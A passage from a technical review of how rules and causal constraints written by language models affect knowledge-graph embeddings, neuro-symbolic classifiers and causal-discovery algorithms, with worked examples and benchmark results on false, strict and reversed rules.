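Here λ is the rule's confidence and C sets the overall strength of the rules. With the paper's best setting, C = 0.01, a rule with λ = 0.8 and b = 0.95 raises the target by about 0.008. The method then trains the embeddings on the recorded facts and these targets, and repeats the process with the new scores. Each increase is small, but training can run for up to 1,000 rounds. If several rules reach the same conclusion, their increases add up, so three variants of one false rule raise the target three times as much as one would.

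The method applies a rule only where the graph doesn't already contain the conclusion, so confidence overstates how often the rule is right about the triples whose scores it changes. In the birthplace example, the 40 confirmed matches drop out, leaving 30 people with a different known birthplace, for whom the rule is wrong, and 30 with no known birthplace. Even if the rule is right for 57% of the unknown cases, only about 17 of the 60 conclusions whose scores it raises are true, or 29%. Guo and colleagues would have excluded this rule because they required a PCA confidence of at least 0.8. But a rule with 56 confirmed, 14 contradicted and 30 unknown matches would just pass, and only about 24 of the 44 conclusions whose scores it raises would be true.

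A true rule can also lead a model to learn something false. *LogicENN* (2019) gives the example of the rule that if A is a hypernym (a broader term) of B, then B is a hyponym (a narrower term) of A. Earlier researchers had added such rules to DistMult, an embedding model that gives a triple the same score in both directions. The model therefore also learns that if A is a hypernym of B, then A is a hyponym of B. Checking the rule against the graph can't reveal this error, because it arises in the model.

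### The missing experiment

The best evidence on weak rules in embedding training comes from Guo and colleagues, who used rules that a search program had mined from the graph. On a graph of general knowledge, 454 rules supplied targets for 74,707 missing triples, or about 165 per rule, and MRR rose from 0.690 without rules to 0.768 with them. They also varied the minimum confidence for rules from 0.1 to 1. A minimum of 0.8 worked best, since higher values left too few rules and lower ones admitted too many doubtful ones. Any minimum between 0.35 and 0.9 gave much better results than using no rules.

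Moderately unreliable rules can therefore help on balance. But each of these rules described a pattern that the search program had found in the graph, and a hallucinated rule may not. MRR also doesn't capture some of the damage, because a false triple with an inflated score lowers MRR only if it outranks the correct answer to a test question.

Later methods also rely on the graph to limit bad rules. *Logic Rules Powered Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) uses only rules above a confidence threshold. *RulE* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) learns an embedding for each rule and calculates the rule's confidence from how well it fits the recorded triples. If the graph lacks counterexamples to a false rule, the rule can pass either check.

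No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train embeddings on generated rules and measure the damage from the false ones, or to add false rules on purpose, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would be simple to design a test that adds known false rules in increasing numbers and tracks the scores of their false conclusions.

The closest recent test, *Large Language Model-Enhanced Symbolic Reasoning for Knowledge Base Completion* (He, Yu and Wang, 2025), combines generated rules with embeddings but doesn't use the rules to train the embeddings. A language model proposes rules from samples of the graph, and the system learns a weight for each rule. On a medical graph with rules from GPT-3.5, replacing the learned weights with equal ones cut MRR from 0.722 to 0.364. An embedding model with no rules scored 0.731. On a graph of general knowledge, MRR fell only from 0.553 to 0.520,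 and He and colleagues suspect that the rules there were better to begin with. With GPT-4's rules for a graph of English words, equal weights did slightly better than learned ones (0.406 against 0.387).

Using a stronger language model to write the rules didn't reliably help. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4 proposed many more rules than GPT-3.5, but the extra ones tended to fit only the sample in the prompt. Luo and colleagues also got worse results from GPT-4 than from the older ChatGPT model, but they suggest this is because larger models write too few rules. Both groups tested models that are now old, and there is little evidence for either explanation.

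### Learning the weights from labeled examples

Language models can also write rules in ordinary English, and researchers can then use labeled examples to measure how useful each rule is. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifying texts, for example predicting which of two tweets people will share more. The language model that writes the rules reads 20 examples and proposes five rules, such as that tweets with stronger emotional language get more retweets. A language model then applies every rule to every training text and returns +1 for one class, −1 for the other, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply.

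The system discards rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the texts. This cutoff ensures breadth but doesn't test accuracy, and it would remove most of the keyword rules from the previous section. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each rule, adds up the weighted votes, and converts the sum into a probability. Training penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. A rule that is usually wrong can get a negative weight, so its votes count in reverse. The system then prompts the generator with the 20 texts that have the largest errors, requests new or revised rules, and keeps at most ten.

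Unlike a label model, the regression has correct labels, so it can detect a mistake that all the rules share. But its only information about each rule is how the language model applies it, so if the language model misapplies a good rule, the regression gives that rule a low weight.

Yang and colleagues compared the regression with three ways of letting the language model make the final decision. The accuracies below, in percent, are for DeepSeek-V3.2.

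| Who decides | Fake reviews | Stress | Headlines | Citations | AI-written text | Retweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 70.9 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 73.5 |
| Language model with rules | 65.7 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 89.6 | 64.4 | 70.8 |
| With rules and weights | 65.4 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.2 | 85.2 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| With rules, weights and the regression's answer | 69.5 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 89.3 | 64.7 | 71.7 |

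Giving the language model the weights made it less accurate on average. Even when it also received the regression's answer, it usually did worse than if it had repeated that answer. Across three language models and six tasks, the regression was best or tied for best in 15 of 18 cases. The language models could propose useful rules but were less reliable at weighing conflicting ones.

### Mining the rules and filtering them with a language model

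*Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) uses a language model to filter rules rather than write them. Its system, NetNomos, mines rules from records of computer-network traffic and keeps only those that hold for every record. The miner often finds thousands of rules, many of them coincidental or pointless. One example is that traffic from port 80 does not come from port 433, which is true of any two different port numbers. GPT-4.1 then removes the rules that make no sense.

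To test the filter, Hè and colleagues made nonsense rules by swapping the conclusions of sensible ones, and used those that still fit the data. When GPT-4.1 could search the web or consult technical documents, at least 98.1% of the rules it kept were sensible, and it kept at most 0.73% of the nonsense rules. But it also kept less than 76.1% of the sensible ones. The researchers consider this strictness useful because every extra rule slows the system down.

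The filter can't add a rule that contradicts the data, so hallucination does less harm here than in ChatRule. If the filter wrongly discards a rule, the remaining set becomes more permissive. If it keeps a rule that holds only by coincidence, the set may forbid valid traffic that never appeared in the records.

NetNomos applies the rules during generation, not in training. While GPT-2, a small language model, generates traffic data piece by piece, a logic solver blocks any continuation that would break a rule. Because the rules don't change the model's weights, an operator can remove a faulty rule without retraining. The solver makes generation about five times slower. The output broke none of the benchmark rules on three of four datasets. It broke some on the fourth, where the miner had missed six of them.

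## Logical constraints built into a classifier

Some systems, unlike NetNomos, train a classifier with the rule in place, so the classifier's weights adapt to errors in the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues tested two such designs with generated rules. The semantic probabilistic layer applies a rule as a hard constraint, and the semantic loss applies it as a soft one.

### A layer that removes forbidden outputs

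For an input x, such as a street picture, the network first gives a probability q(y | x) to every combination y of output values. The layer multiplies this by a factor c(y), which is zero if y violates the constraint K, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(y | x; K) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z

Here Z is the sum of q(y | x) · c(y) over all combinations. In the simplest case, c(y) is 1 for every permitted combination, so Z is the total probability that the network originally gave to the permitted combinations.

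Adding up all combinations one by one soon becomes impossible. A four-by-four sudoku with a yes-or-no value for each digit in each cell has 2⁶⁴ combinations. Before training, a compiler therefore converts the formula once into a circuit of sums and products that computes Z exactly.

Training then raises the probability of the correct answer, p(y | x; K), on labeled examples. This can correct for a permissive rule, because the labels never contain the invalid combinations the rule allows. But if a rule is so strict that it forbids a correct answer, training can't fix the error, because the layer multiplies that answer's probability by zero, whatever the network learns. For example, the strict rule from the first section, "if the light is green, the car moves forward", forbids the correct answer for a picture of a car waiting at a green light behind an accident. If the network gives 90% to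 the correct answer, 6% to "green, blocked, moves forward" and 4% to "red, blocked, stays put", the layer cuts the correct answer to zero and scales the other two up to 60% and 40%.

The learner now predicts that the car drives into the accident, and its output does not show that the network had strongly favored another answer.

### A penalty for breaking the rule

The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds:

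semantic loss = −log Σ p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · pₙ(yₙ)

The sum runs over the combinations that satisfy the rule, and the product treats the n output values as independent. The correct driving rule fails only when the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not move. If the network gives probability g to a green light, c to a clear road and f to the car moving forward, the rule holds with probability 1 − g · c · (1 − f). With g = c = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this probability is 0.43 and the loss is 0.84.

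The network can reduce this loss to 0.18 by raising f to 0.8, or to 0.13 by keeping f at 0.3 and lowering g to 0.2. As with the embeddings in the previous section, a rule can change the network's prediction for its premise as well as its conclusion, and only the labels keep the network from predicting that the light is not green.

Training minimizes a weighted sum:

total loss = classification loss + λ · semantic loss

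The number λ sets the strength of the rule, and Bortolotti and colleagues used 1. If a strict rule forbids the correct answer, the two terms pull in opposite directions. Let p be the probability that the network gives to this answer, and suppose it gives none to other forbidden ones. The total is then −log p − λ · log(1 − p), which is lowest at

p = 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the learner ends up giving the correct answer a probability of 50%, and with λ = 9, 10%. The number of such pictures doesn't affect these probabilities, because each picture adds both a label and a penalty. So λ determines whether the labels outweigh the rule.

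At λ = 1 the learner may still label the waiting car correctly. A joint probability of 50% for "green" and "stays put" could come from probabilities of about 71% for each, and a program that accepts every value above 50% would then output both. At λ = 9 each would be near 32%, and the program would output neither.

### A reversed rule

A generator can also reverse an implication and write "if the car moves forward, the light is green and the road is clear". The correct rule admits seven of the eight combinations of green, clear and forward. The reversed rule admits five, because it excludes the three in which the car moves forward on a red light, on a blocked road, or both. Four combinations satisfy both rules, so the reversed rule has a precision of 4/5 = 0.80, a recall of 4/7 = 0.57 and an F1 of 0.67.

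The reversed rule scores much worse than the strict rule about green lights, which scored 0.92, but it may do less damage in practice. The calculation gives each combination equal weight, although some occur more often on roads than others. The correct rule doesn't cover red lights, so driving through one counts as valid. If the pictures never show a car doing so, or moving forward on a blocked road, the reversed rule forbids nothing the learner needs to predict, whereas the strict rule forbids something that happens every day. The reversed rule is still useless, because it allows "green, clear, stays put".

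### Rules that contradict each other

The first section combined the driving rule with the rule that a car stays still if a pedestrian is at the crossing. Suppose a learner has one output, a, for "green light, clear road and a pedestrian", and another, b, for "the car moves forward". The two rules then become "a implies b" and "a implies not b".

The first fails when a is true and b is false, which has probability p(a) · (1 − p(b)). The second fails when both are true, with probability p(a) · p(b). A learner that pays a penalty equal to each probability pays

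p(a) · (1 − p(b)) + p(a) · p(b) = p(a)

The total penalty does not depend on b, the car's motion, so the learner can reduce it only by lowering p(a). Two reasonable rules about what a car should do therefore train the learner to predict that pedestrians never stand at an open crossing when the light is green.

The semantic loss gives the same result. If one formula contains both rules, every output that satisfies it sets a to false, so the loss is −log(1 − p(a)). For a picture in which a is true, p(a) again settles at 1/(1 + λ), or 50% at λ = 1. If a is true in only a share r of the pictures that look alike to the network, p(a) settles at r/(1 + λ), which at λ = 1 is below the cutoff for predicting a. The strict rule's penalty could be split between two values, leaving both above 50%, but here it falls entirely on a. The layer sets p(a) to zero.

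This conflict is hard to notice because the pair still permits many outputs. If no output satisfied the rules, as with "the car always moves forward" and "the car always stays put", Z would be zero, so the layer would divide zero by zero and the semantic loss would be infinite. Training would stop, and somebody would have to look at the rules.

### Eighteen tasks with generated rules

Bortolotti and colleagues published the benchmark auto-nesy-bench in October 2026 to measure the quality of generated constraints and their effect on a classifier. It has 18 tasks. In one, the classifier reads two handwritten digits and outputs the digits and their sum. In another, it finds up to four conditions in a chest X-ray and assigns a severity code that depends on how many there are. Others involve driving scenes, restaurant reviews, sudoku and rankings of sushi. The experts' formulas use between 9 and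 102 yes-or-no variables.

The generator receives a description of the rule and a complete list of the variables with their meanings. In practice, someone would first have to decide which variables the problem needs, which is difficult. A program then compares the generator's output with the expert formula and calculates precision, recall and F1, using close estimates of the counts for the larger tasks.

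The eleven generators have 8 to 117 billion parameters. Each wrote its rules under ten configurations, which paired two prompt styles with five output formats. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the best average F1, at 0.786, while Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.040. A formula that no program could use counted as zero.

Scores depended heavily on the configuration. Models did better when they wrote Python code for a constraint library (0.575 on average) than when they wrote the numeric format that logic solvers read (0.364). With its best configuration, GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.984. F1 was about 0.14 lower for formulas with ten times as many clauses. On a separate set of 85 combinatorial problems, some with over a million variables, GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.324. The comparison did not include proprietary models, so these figures may understate what the strongest current generators can do.

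For the second stage, the researchers trained a classifier with each generated rule and compared it with one trained on the expert's rule. The generated rules came from GPT-OSS-120B, OLMo 3 (32 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion), which each reasoned step by step from a detailed description and then wrote Python code. GPT-OSS-120B gave a usable result on all 18 tasks, while OLMo failed on 6 and Qwen on 7. On the tasks that worked, the classifier's F1 changed by less than 0.03 on average for every generator. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that generated rules, when available, perform comparably to expert ones.

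### What the small average measures

In that comparison, 37 of the 41 classifiers trained with a correct rule. The generated formula admitted the same combinations as the expert's, so there was no error to pass on. Of the four false rules, two were too permissive, one was too strict, and one was both. The average therefore shows that good generators with detailed instructions often write correct rules, but it gives little evidence of how a false rule affects a classifier.

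Even correct rules changed the scores. On a task with patterns of colored shapes, F1 was 0.09 lower with GPT-OSS-120B's rule than with the expert rule, although the two were logically equivalent. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, all three generators wrote correct rules, yet F1 fell by 0.08 or 0.09 for each classifier. Qwen's correct rule for sudoku raised F1 by 0.05. Bortolotti and colleagues explain that equivalent formulas can compile into different circuits, with different numbers of parameters for the network to set, so they had to tune the training separately for each. Chance probably explains some of the variation, but the nearly identical losses on CIFAR-100 point to a systematic effect of how the generated code compiles.

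This makes small differences hard to interpret. Most of the four false rules changed F1 by no more than correct rules did. The strict one, which Qwen wrote for a smaller version of the shapes task with two pictures of two shapes each, had a larger effect. It admitted only 2% of the valid combinations, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Correct rules from the other two generators also lowered F1 by 0.04 to 0.05 on this task, so perhaps half of the drop comes from the rule being false.

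A loss of that size seems small for a rule that forbids 98% of the right answers, because the scoring on this task appears to count each value separately. A learner can get the color of one shape wrong and still earn credit for everything else. An ordinary network trained without any rule reached 86% accuracy on the task, although a third of its outputs broke the expert rule and so must have contained an error. The strict rule therefore harms a user who needs the whole answer far more than the score reflects.

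All 41 classifiers had perfect consistency, meaning that every prediction satisfied the expert rule. But an overly strict rule can't lower consistency when the layer enforces it, because every output it allows also satisfies the expert rule. The classifier then gives answers that obey the expert rule but are wrong for the picture. Even a correct rule leaves room for error, since a network can satisfy it with the wrong internal concepts.

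The figure of 0.03 excludes the 13 failures. Five came from false rules, three that no output could satisfy and two that left out variables. In four cases the generator produced no formula, and in the other four the training software failed on the formula. The published scores imply an average loss of about 0.02, but if each failure counted as an F1 of zero, it would be about 0.23 for OLMo and 0.27 for Qwen. Counting failures as zero overstates the loss, since a user who gets an error message can train without the rule.

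### When more of the rules were false

The appendix of the same paper has better evidence. Bortolotti and colleagues repeated the experiment with shorter descriptions. For the sum of two digits, the detailed version states that each digit has exactly one value from 0 to 9, while the short one only requires the sum to equal the first digit plus the second. With the short descriptions, only 22 of 40 usable rules were exactly correct, and the average loss rose to between 0.12 and 0.15. Among the rules that weren't equivalent to the expert's, the average loss was between 0.19 and 0.28.

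The table shows some of the false rules from this experiment. The size column gives the number of combinations the rule allows divided by the number the expert rule allows. The change in F1 is relative to training with the expert rule for the layer, and to training with no rule for the semantic loss.

| Task and generator | Error | Size | F1 change, layer | F1 change, semantic loss | Consistency change, semantic loss |
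|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, GPT-OSS | Strict | 0.94 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Two pairs of shapes, GPT-OSS | Strict | 0.02 | −0.36 | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, GPT-OSS | Both | 3.38 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Chest X-rays, OLMo | Both | 1.00 | −0.54 | −0.09 | −0.88 |
| Driving scenes, Qwen | Both | 7.81 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, OLMo | Permissive | 19.25 | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
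| Sum of two digits, Qwen | Permissive | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

The permissive rules did almost no harm. OLMo's rule for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, admitted 19 times as many combinations as it should have. With the layer, the classifier lost 0.07, compared with 0.06 with OLMo's correct rule in the first experiment. The labels corrected nearly all of the error, as the formula for the layer predicts. This holds for test data that resemble the training data. If the classifier is given unusual pictures, a permissive rule could let through an invalid answer that a correct rule would have blocked.

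With GPT-OSS's rule for chest X-rays, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.26, even though the rule may forbid only one valid combination. The task has 16 valid combinations, one for each pattern of four findings, and the rule's size of 0.94 is consistent with admitting 15 of them. Judged as a formula, such a rule would have an F1 of 0.97. The prompt requires exactly one "emergency code" to hold, so the generator may have left "healthy" out of the codes. That would forbid every X-ray with no findings, which is a single combination but possibly a very common one.

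OLMo's rule for the same task allowed the same number of combinations as the expert rule, but they were the wrong ones, and the classifier's accuracy with the layer was zero. For driving scenes, the rules written by OLMo and Qwen also let the classifier break the expert's requirements, and none of the predictions made with Qwen's rule met them.

Circuits also differed more than before. All three generators wrote a correct rule for sudoku from the short description, but F1 still fell by 0.23, 0.36 and 0.49, so some losses in this experiment don't come from false rules. But the losses from strict rules and rules with both errors are much larger than those from most correct rules, and occur on tasks where correct rules did little harm.

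Correct rules bring a small gain in accuracy. Averaged over the 18 tasks, the published F1 is 0.73 for the layer with expert rules and 0.71 for the same networks with an ordinary output layer and no rule. The comparison is rough, because the researchers tuned the training for the layer. The larger benefit is consistency. Without a rule, only 6% of predicted sushi rankings gave every item exactly one rank, and the layer raised that to 100%. This is a strong reason to use the layer when rankings must be valid. If the only goal is higher accuracy, these figures suggest a gain of about 0.02 from a correct rule and a risk of losing about 0.2 from a false one.

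### The same rules as soft constraints

With detailed descriptions and correct rules, the semantic loss raised the share of valid sushi rankings from 6% to between 88% and 97% and left F1 almost unchanged on average. On harder tasks, the outputs of models trained with the loss fell well short of perfect consistency. In the larger shapes task, only about a fifth of outputs satisfied the expert rule, with or without the semantic loss.

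With the rules from short descriptions, F1 fell less under the penalty than under the layer in nearly every case. Of the 18 rules that weren't shown to be correct and that both methods could train with, 17 lowered F1 less under the penalty, and the last made no difference. Some of the gap comes from the different baselines and circuits, but these can't easily explain a difference as large as the one for driving scenes, where F1 fell by 0.01 under the penalty and 0.28 under the layer.

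Consistency fell more. After training with OLMo's rule for chest X-rays, only 2% of the learner's outputs satisfied the expert rule, compared with 91% for a network trained without a rule. The learner's F1 was still 0.48, so it often chose the right severity code but gave findings that didn't match it. Bortolotti and colleagues describe this as a compromise between two losses that may satisfy neither the formula nor the labels, and the same conflict leaves the waiting car at 50%.

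Across the tasks, the average gain in consistency from the penalty fell from about 0.10 with detailed descriptions to 0.03 for two of the generators, and OLMo's rules made consistency slightly worse than using no rule (−0.02). The soft constraint therefore protects the learner's accuracy from false rules, but the gain in consistency, which was the main reason for adding a rule, can disappear.

OLMo's permissive rule for finding the shortest path across a game map is an exception to the pattern. With detailed descriptions, it lowered F1 by 0.16, while GPT-OSS's permissive rule of the same size raised it by 0.07. The standard deviation between training runs with OLMo's rule was 0.20, so a few bad runs probably explain the drop.

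### Repair after an error message

When a program can't run a generated formula, the generator receives the formula again with the error message, and either returns a new version or replies that no correction is needed. The program fixes trivial faults, such as a missing import or a wrong clause count, without calling the generator. The checks cover undeclared variables, code that crashes and code that runs too long. A frequent formatting error was the omission of the markers that show where the formula begins and ends.

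This kind of correction fixes only errors that stop a formula from running. The reversed driving rule is valid code, so it never triggers an error message. Requiring the formula to run could even be harmful if the generator removes an error by deleting a condition it failed to express, though no experiment here tests that.

A program could detect two more defects without any knowledge of the domain. It could use a logic solver to find formulas that no output satisfies, and it could check for formulas that leave out variables. Neither defect is on the list of errors that trigger a correction, yet together they account for all five of the failures caused by false rules in the first experiment and most of the failures in the second. In one failure from the second experiment, Qwen's rule for multiplying two digits left out 45 of the 102 variables. These stood for products that no two digits can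 produce, such as 11 and 13, and the rule should have set them to false.

Labeled examples can show that a rule is too strict. If the labels cover every output value, a program can count, before training starts, how many of them the rule forbids. Bortolotti and colleagues note that the rule admitting 2% of valid combinations excluded most of the labels in the training data, so this count would have exposed it. It would probably have caught the X-ray rule too. A few forbidden labels might be labeling mistakes, but a rule that forbids a tenth of the labels is almost certainly wrong. The count misses permissive rules, which matter least, and strict rules about rare cases that the training data lacks.

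Logical checks alone can mislead. In *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) have language models propose lemmas, intermediate steps that help a solver complete a proof. One proposed lemma was that any number plus zero equals zero, which contradicts the axiom that any number plus zero equals itself. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the solver could "prove" the goal with this lemma, and the lemma would pass a test of whether it helps. Feng and colleagues therefore accept a proof only after the solver has also derived each lemma from the axioms. Their system solved about 25% more of 706 problems than existing solvers. A rule about traffic can't be derived from axioms, so it has to be checked against labeled data instead.

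### Keeping the most trusted rules that fit together

When rules contradict each other, one option is to drop as little as possible. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles. A language model translates the puzzle into formulas, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the system looks for the consistent subset with the greatest total confidence and drops the rest.

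The confidence of a formula comes from how certain the language model was while writing it:

confidence = exp(−H)

H is the average entropy per token, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible next pieces of text. Suppose the driving rule has an H of 0.1, which gives a confidence of 0.90, and the pedestrian rule has an H of 0.35, which gives 0.70. If the picture definitely shows a green light, a clear road and a pedestrian, the system resolves the conflict by keeping the driving rule, and the car dangerously moves forward. The confidence score reflects how narrowly the generator spread its probability while writing each rule, which has little to do with which rule should take priority.

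Adding up confidence also gives repeated rules more weight. Two copies of a false rule, each with a confidence of 0.6, outweigh a correct rule at 0.9, much as near-identical labeling functions outvote an independent one. A misconception that the generator repeats every time may also have low entropy, and therefore high confidence.

Wang and colleagues tested their system on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. On ProofWriter, a set of deduction problems, GPT-4o using the system answered 98.0% correctly, compared with 90.0% for Logic-LM, an older method that also passes translated formulas to a solver. On FOLIO, which has longer sentences and relies more on common sense, the system scored 75.2% and Logic-LM scored 76.1%. The system also searches for missing facts that would settle an ambiguous answer, so the gain on ProofWriter can't be credited to the subset method alone. These tests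 measure reasoning and didn't involve training a classifier with the surviving rules.

Moving the method to training would raise a problem that puzzles don't have. A puzzle includes the facts of the case, so a conflict between two rules makes the whole set unsatisfiable and the solver finds it. A training constraint contains only the rules. The rules "a implies b" and "a implies not b" are satisfiable together as long as a is false, so the solver reports no conflict, the system drops neither rule, and the learner is trained to treat a as always false. To find such conflicts, a program would have to take each pair of rules, assume that both premises hold, and use the solver to check whether any output is still possible. For the driving rule and the pedestrian rule, none is. Somebody would still have to decide which rule should give way, and that choice would apply to every picture, whereas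 a reasoning system can choose again for each puzzle.

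## Cause-and-effect constraints in causal discovery

Counting the labels a driving rule forbids can show that the rule is too strict, but causal discovery has no such labels. An algorithm has to infer which variables cause which from a table of observations that doesn't record causes. A generator can supply this missing knowledge, but some of its mistakes can't be detected from the data because the causes aren't recorded there.

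### From a table to a graph

The algorithm's output is a directed acyclic graph, a causal graph in which each arrow, or edge, marks a direct effect and no route along the arrows returns to its starting point. Suppose rain makes a road wet and a wet road makes cars skid:

rain → wet road → skid

In daily records, rain and skidding tend to occur together. But among days with a wet road, skids are equally common with and without rain, because sprinkler water is just as slippery. The graph implies this independence, because rain affects skidding only through the road. Score-based algorithms search for the graph that best fits such patterns, with a penalty for extra edges. Constraint-based algorithms test the independences one by one, remove the link between two variables if they test as independent, and then try to determine the direction of each remaining link.

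The reversed graph, skid → wet road → rain, implies the same independences, so these algorithms can't tell the two graphs apart, however many days the table covers. A person who knows that skidding doesn't cause rain can rule out the reversed graph, and so can a language model.

### What a causal statement turns into

*Causal Structure Learning Supervised by Large Language Model* (Ban, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use the statement "X causes Y". A required edge forces the graph to contain an arrow from X to Y. A required path forces it to contain a route from X to Y, which may pass through other variables. A required order only forbids Y from being a direct or indirect cause of X. Each form implies the next, so the required edge is the strongest claim and the easiest to get wrong.

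The choice between requiring an edge and requiring a path matters because language models confuse direct causes with indirect ones. Ban and colleagues asked GPT-4 about pairs of variables from Alarm, a network of 37 variables for monitoring hospital patients. Of the pairs for which GPT-4 answered that the first variable causes the second, 33% had an edge from the first to the second, 28% had only an indirect path, 37% had no path in either direction, and 2% had the opposite edge. Two thirds of these answers would be false if used as required edges, and 39% would be false if used as required paths.

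Instead of excluding every graph that violates the statement, a soft constraint gives the statement a prior probability P. It adds log P to the score of each graph that obeys the statement and log(1 − P) to the score of each graph that doesn't, so obeying is worth

log P − log(1 − P) = log(P / (1 − P))

Ban and colleagues set P to 0.99999, which makes the advantage about 11.5. A graph without the edge can then score higher only if it fits the data about 100,000 times better.

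### One false edge, several wrong ones

The usual measure of error is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the learned graph into the true one.

Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, where A is rain, B is a wet road and C is a skid, but the generator requires C → A. Keeping both true edges would create a cycle, so the algorithm must reverse or drop at least one of them. Dropping one doesn't fit the data. Without B → C, for example, the graph C → A → B implies that wet roads and skidding are unrelated on days with the same weather. The best-fitting graph therefore links every pair of variables and reverses at least one true edge, so the single false statement produces an SHD of 2 or 3.

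Chen, Ban and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning*, sort false edges by their relation to the true graph. An order-consistent edge skips an intermediate step, an order-reversed edge reverses the true direction, and an irrelevant edge joins variables with no path between them. They prove that, with enough data, an order-consistent or irrelevant edge adds no other errors to the graph, apart from changes that leave the graph's independences the same. An order-reversed edge can also make neighboring edges wrong.

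They tested this on random graphs with 20 variables and 20 edges. With no required edges, the average SHD was 10.0. The table shows the results when they required six false edges of one type. Its examples add a sprinkler that also wets the road. The next part explains the structure counted in the last column.

| Type of false edge | Example | SHD | Quasi-circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.0 | 5.3 |
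| Order-consistent | Rain → skid | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| Irrelevant | Rain → sprinkler | 18.7 | 10.1 |
| Reversed, indirect | Skid → rain | 22.7 | 22.4 |
| Reversed, direct | Wet road → rain | 27.9 | 29.6 |

Each directly reversed edge added about three errors. Each order-consistent edge added only half an error, because it put two variables in the right order, which kept the algorithm from reversing other edges. Each irrelevant edge added about 1.5 errors. This is more than the theorem allows, presumably because the theorem assumes sufficient data and the experiment had a finite sample.

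It takes several true edges to make up for one false edge. On Alarm, Chen and colleagues had to add 4.1 true edges on average to offset each false one when they used hill climbing, a search that changes one edge at a time, and 8.4 when they used PC, a standard constraint-based algorithm.

The researchers drew these false edges at random, but a language model makes a different mix of errors. Nearly all of GPT-4's false statements about Alarm in the direction described above were of the two milder types. On Barley, a network about growing barley, 24% of GPT-4's "first causes second" answers reversed the true direction. The harm from generated edges therefore depends on the generator's knowledge of the subject as well as the number of edges it gets wrong.

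### Finding reversed edges by their triangles

Suppose rain and a sprinkler each make the road wet, independently of each other, and the generator requires the edge wet road → rain. If the algorithm keeps the true edge from the sprinkler, the graph is sprinkler → wet road → rain. This graph implies that rain and the sprinkler are unrelated on days with a wet road. But they are related in the data, because if the road is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. The algorithm therefore adds a false edge between the sprinkler and rain.

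If that edge points to rain, two routes run from the sprinkler to rain, one direct and one through the road. Chen and colleagues call two such routes, which share only their start and end, a quasi-circle. It looks like a cycle without the arrowheads. They prove that reversed edges create extra quasi-circles under certain conditions, while order-consistent and irrelevant edges need not create any.

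The detection method learns a graph with all the required edges in place, then treats every required edge that is part of a triangle as suspicious. It reverses these edges and learns the graph again. If a reversed edge is also part of a triangle, the method removes the requirement and forbids any edge between the two variables. It repeats this process until no suspicious edges remain or it reaches a set number of rounds.

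The proof assumes sufficient data, and for directly reversed edges it also assumes that a neighboring true edge keeps its direction. The second assumption can fail in a simple chain. If the sprinkler isn't in the table and the generator requires skid → wet road, the algorithm can also reverse rain → wet road and return skid → wet road → rain. This graph fits the data perfectly and contains no triangle, but both arrows are backwards.

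On four well-known networks with 1,000 to 4,000 observations, the method caught between 37% and 70% of the false edges and kept about 90% of the true ones. Chen and colleagues put the share of false edges caught at about 60%, though their published figures average closer to 54%. On Alarm, four false edges raised the SHD from 23 to 30.9, and the check brought it down to 22.9. But true edges can also belong to triangles, and when all four required edges were correct, the check raised the SHD from 19.4 to 20.6.

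### Asking only about edges the data suggest

Preventing false constraints may work better than finding them afterward. Ban and colleagues' system, ILS-CSL, learns a graph from the data alone and then queries GPT-4 about each edge. If the answer reverses the cause and effect, the system requires the reversed edge. If the answer is that the two are unrelated, the system forbids an edge in either direction. If the answer confirms the edge or is uncertain, the system adds no constraint. It then learns the graph again and repeats the queries until no new constraints appear.

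The method adds no constraint when GPT-4's output agrees with an edge, because the data already support that edge and GPT-4 might have labeled an indirect cause as a direct one. If so, requiring the edge would lock in an error that the algorithm could otherwise correct.

Ban and colleagues estimated how many false constraints this avoids by testing GPT-4 on up to 20 pairs of each type from each of eight networks. GPT-4 reported a causal link in 56% of pairs that had none, and it reversed 15% of the links that existed, direct or indirect. Of the direct links alone, it reversed only 3% and denied 5%. From these rates, they calculate that asking about every pair among N variables would give 0.36 · N(N − 1)/2 false constraints, while ILS-CSL would give about 0.10N. For Alarm, which has 37 variables, asking about every pair would give 240 false constraints and ILS-CSL about 4.

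This is an extrapolation from average error rates, not a count of false constraints. Much of the reduction comes from asking fewer questions, about 40 instead of 666. The share of questions that lead to a false constraint also falls, from 36% to about 9%, because GPT-4 is good at choosing the direction of a link that exists.

The table below compares ILS-CSL with an earlier method from the same group. The earlier method gave GPT-4 the whole list of variables, asked for the causal links it was most confident about, and required the learned graph to contain a path for each. Both methods used hard constraints. The numbers are SHD divided by the number of true edges, so lower is better.

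| Network | Variables | Observations | Data alone | Required paths | ILS-CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Asia | 8 | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
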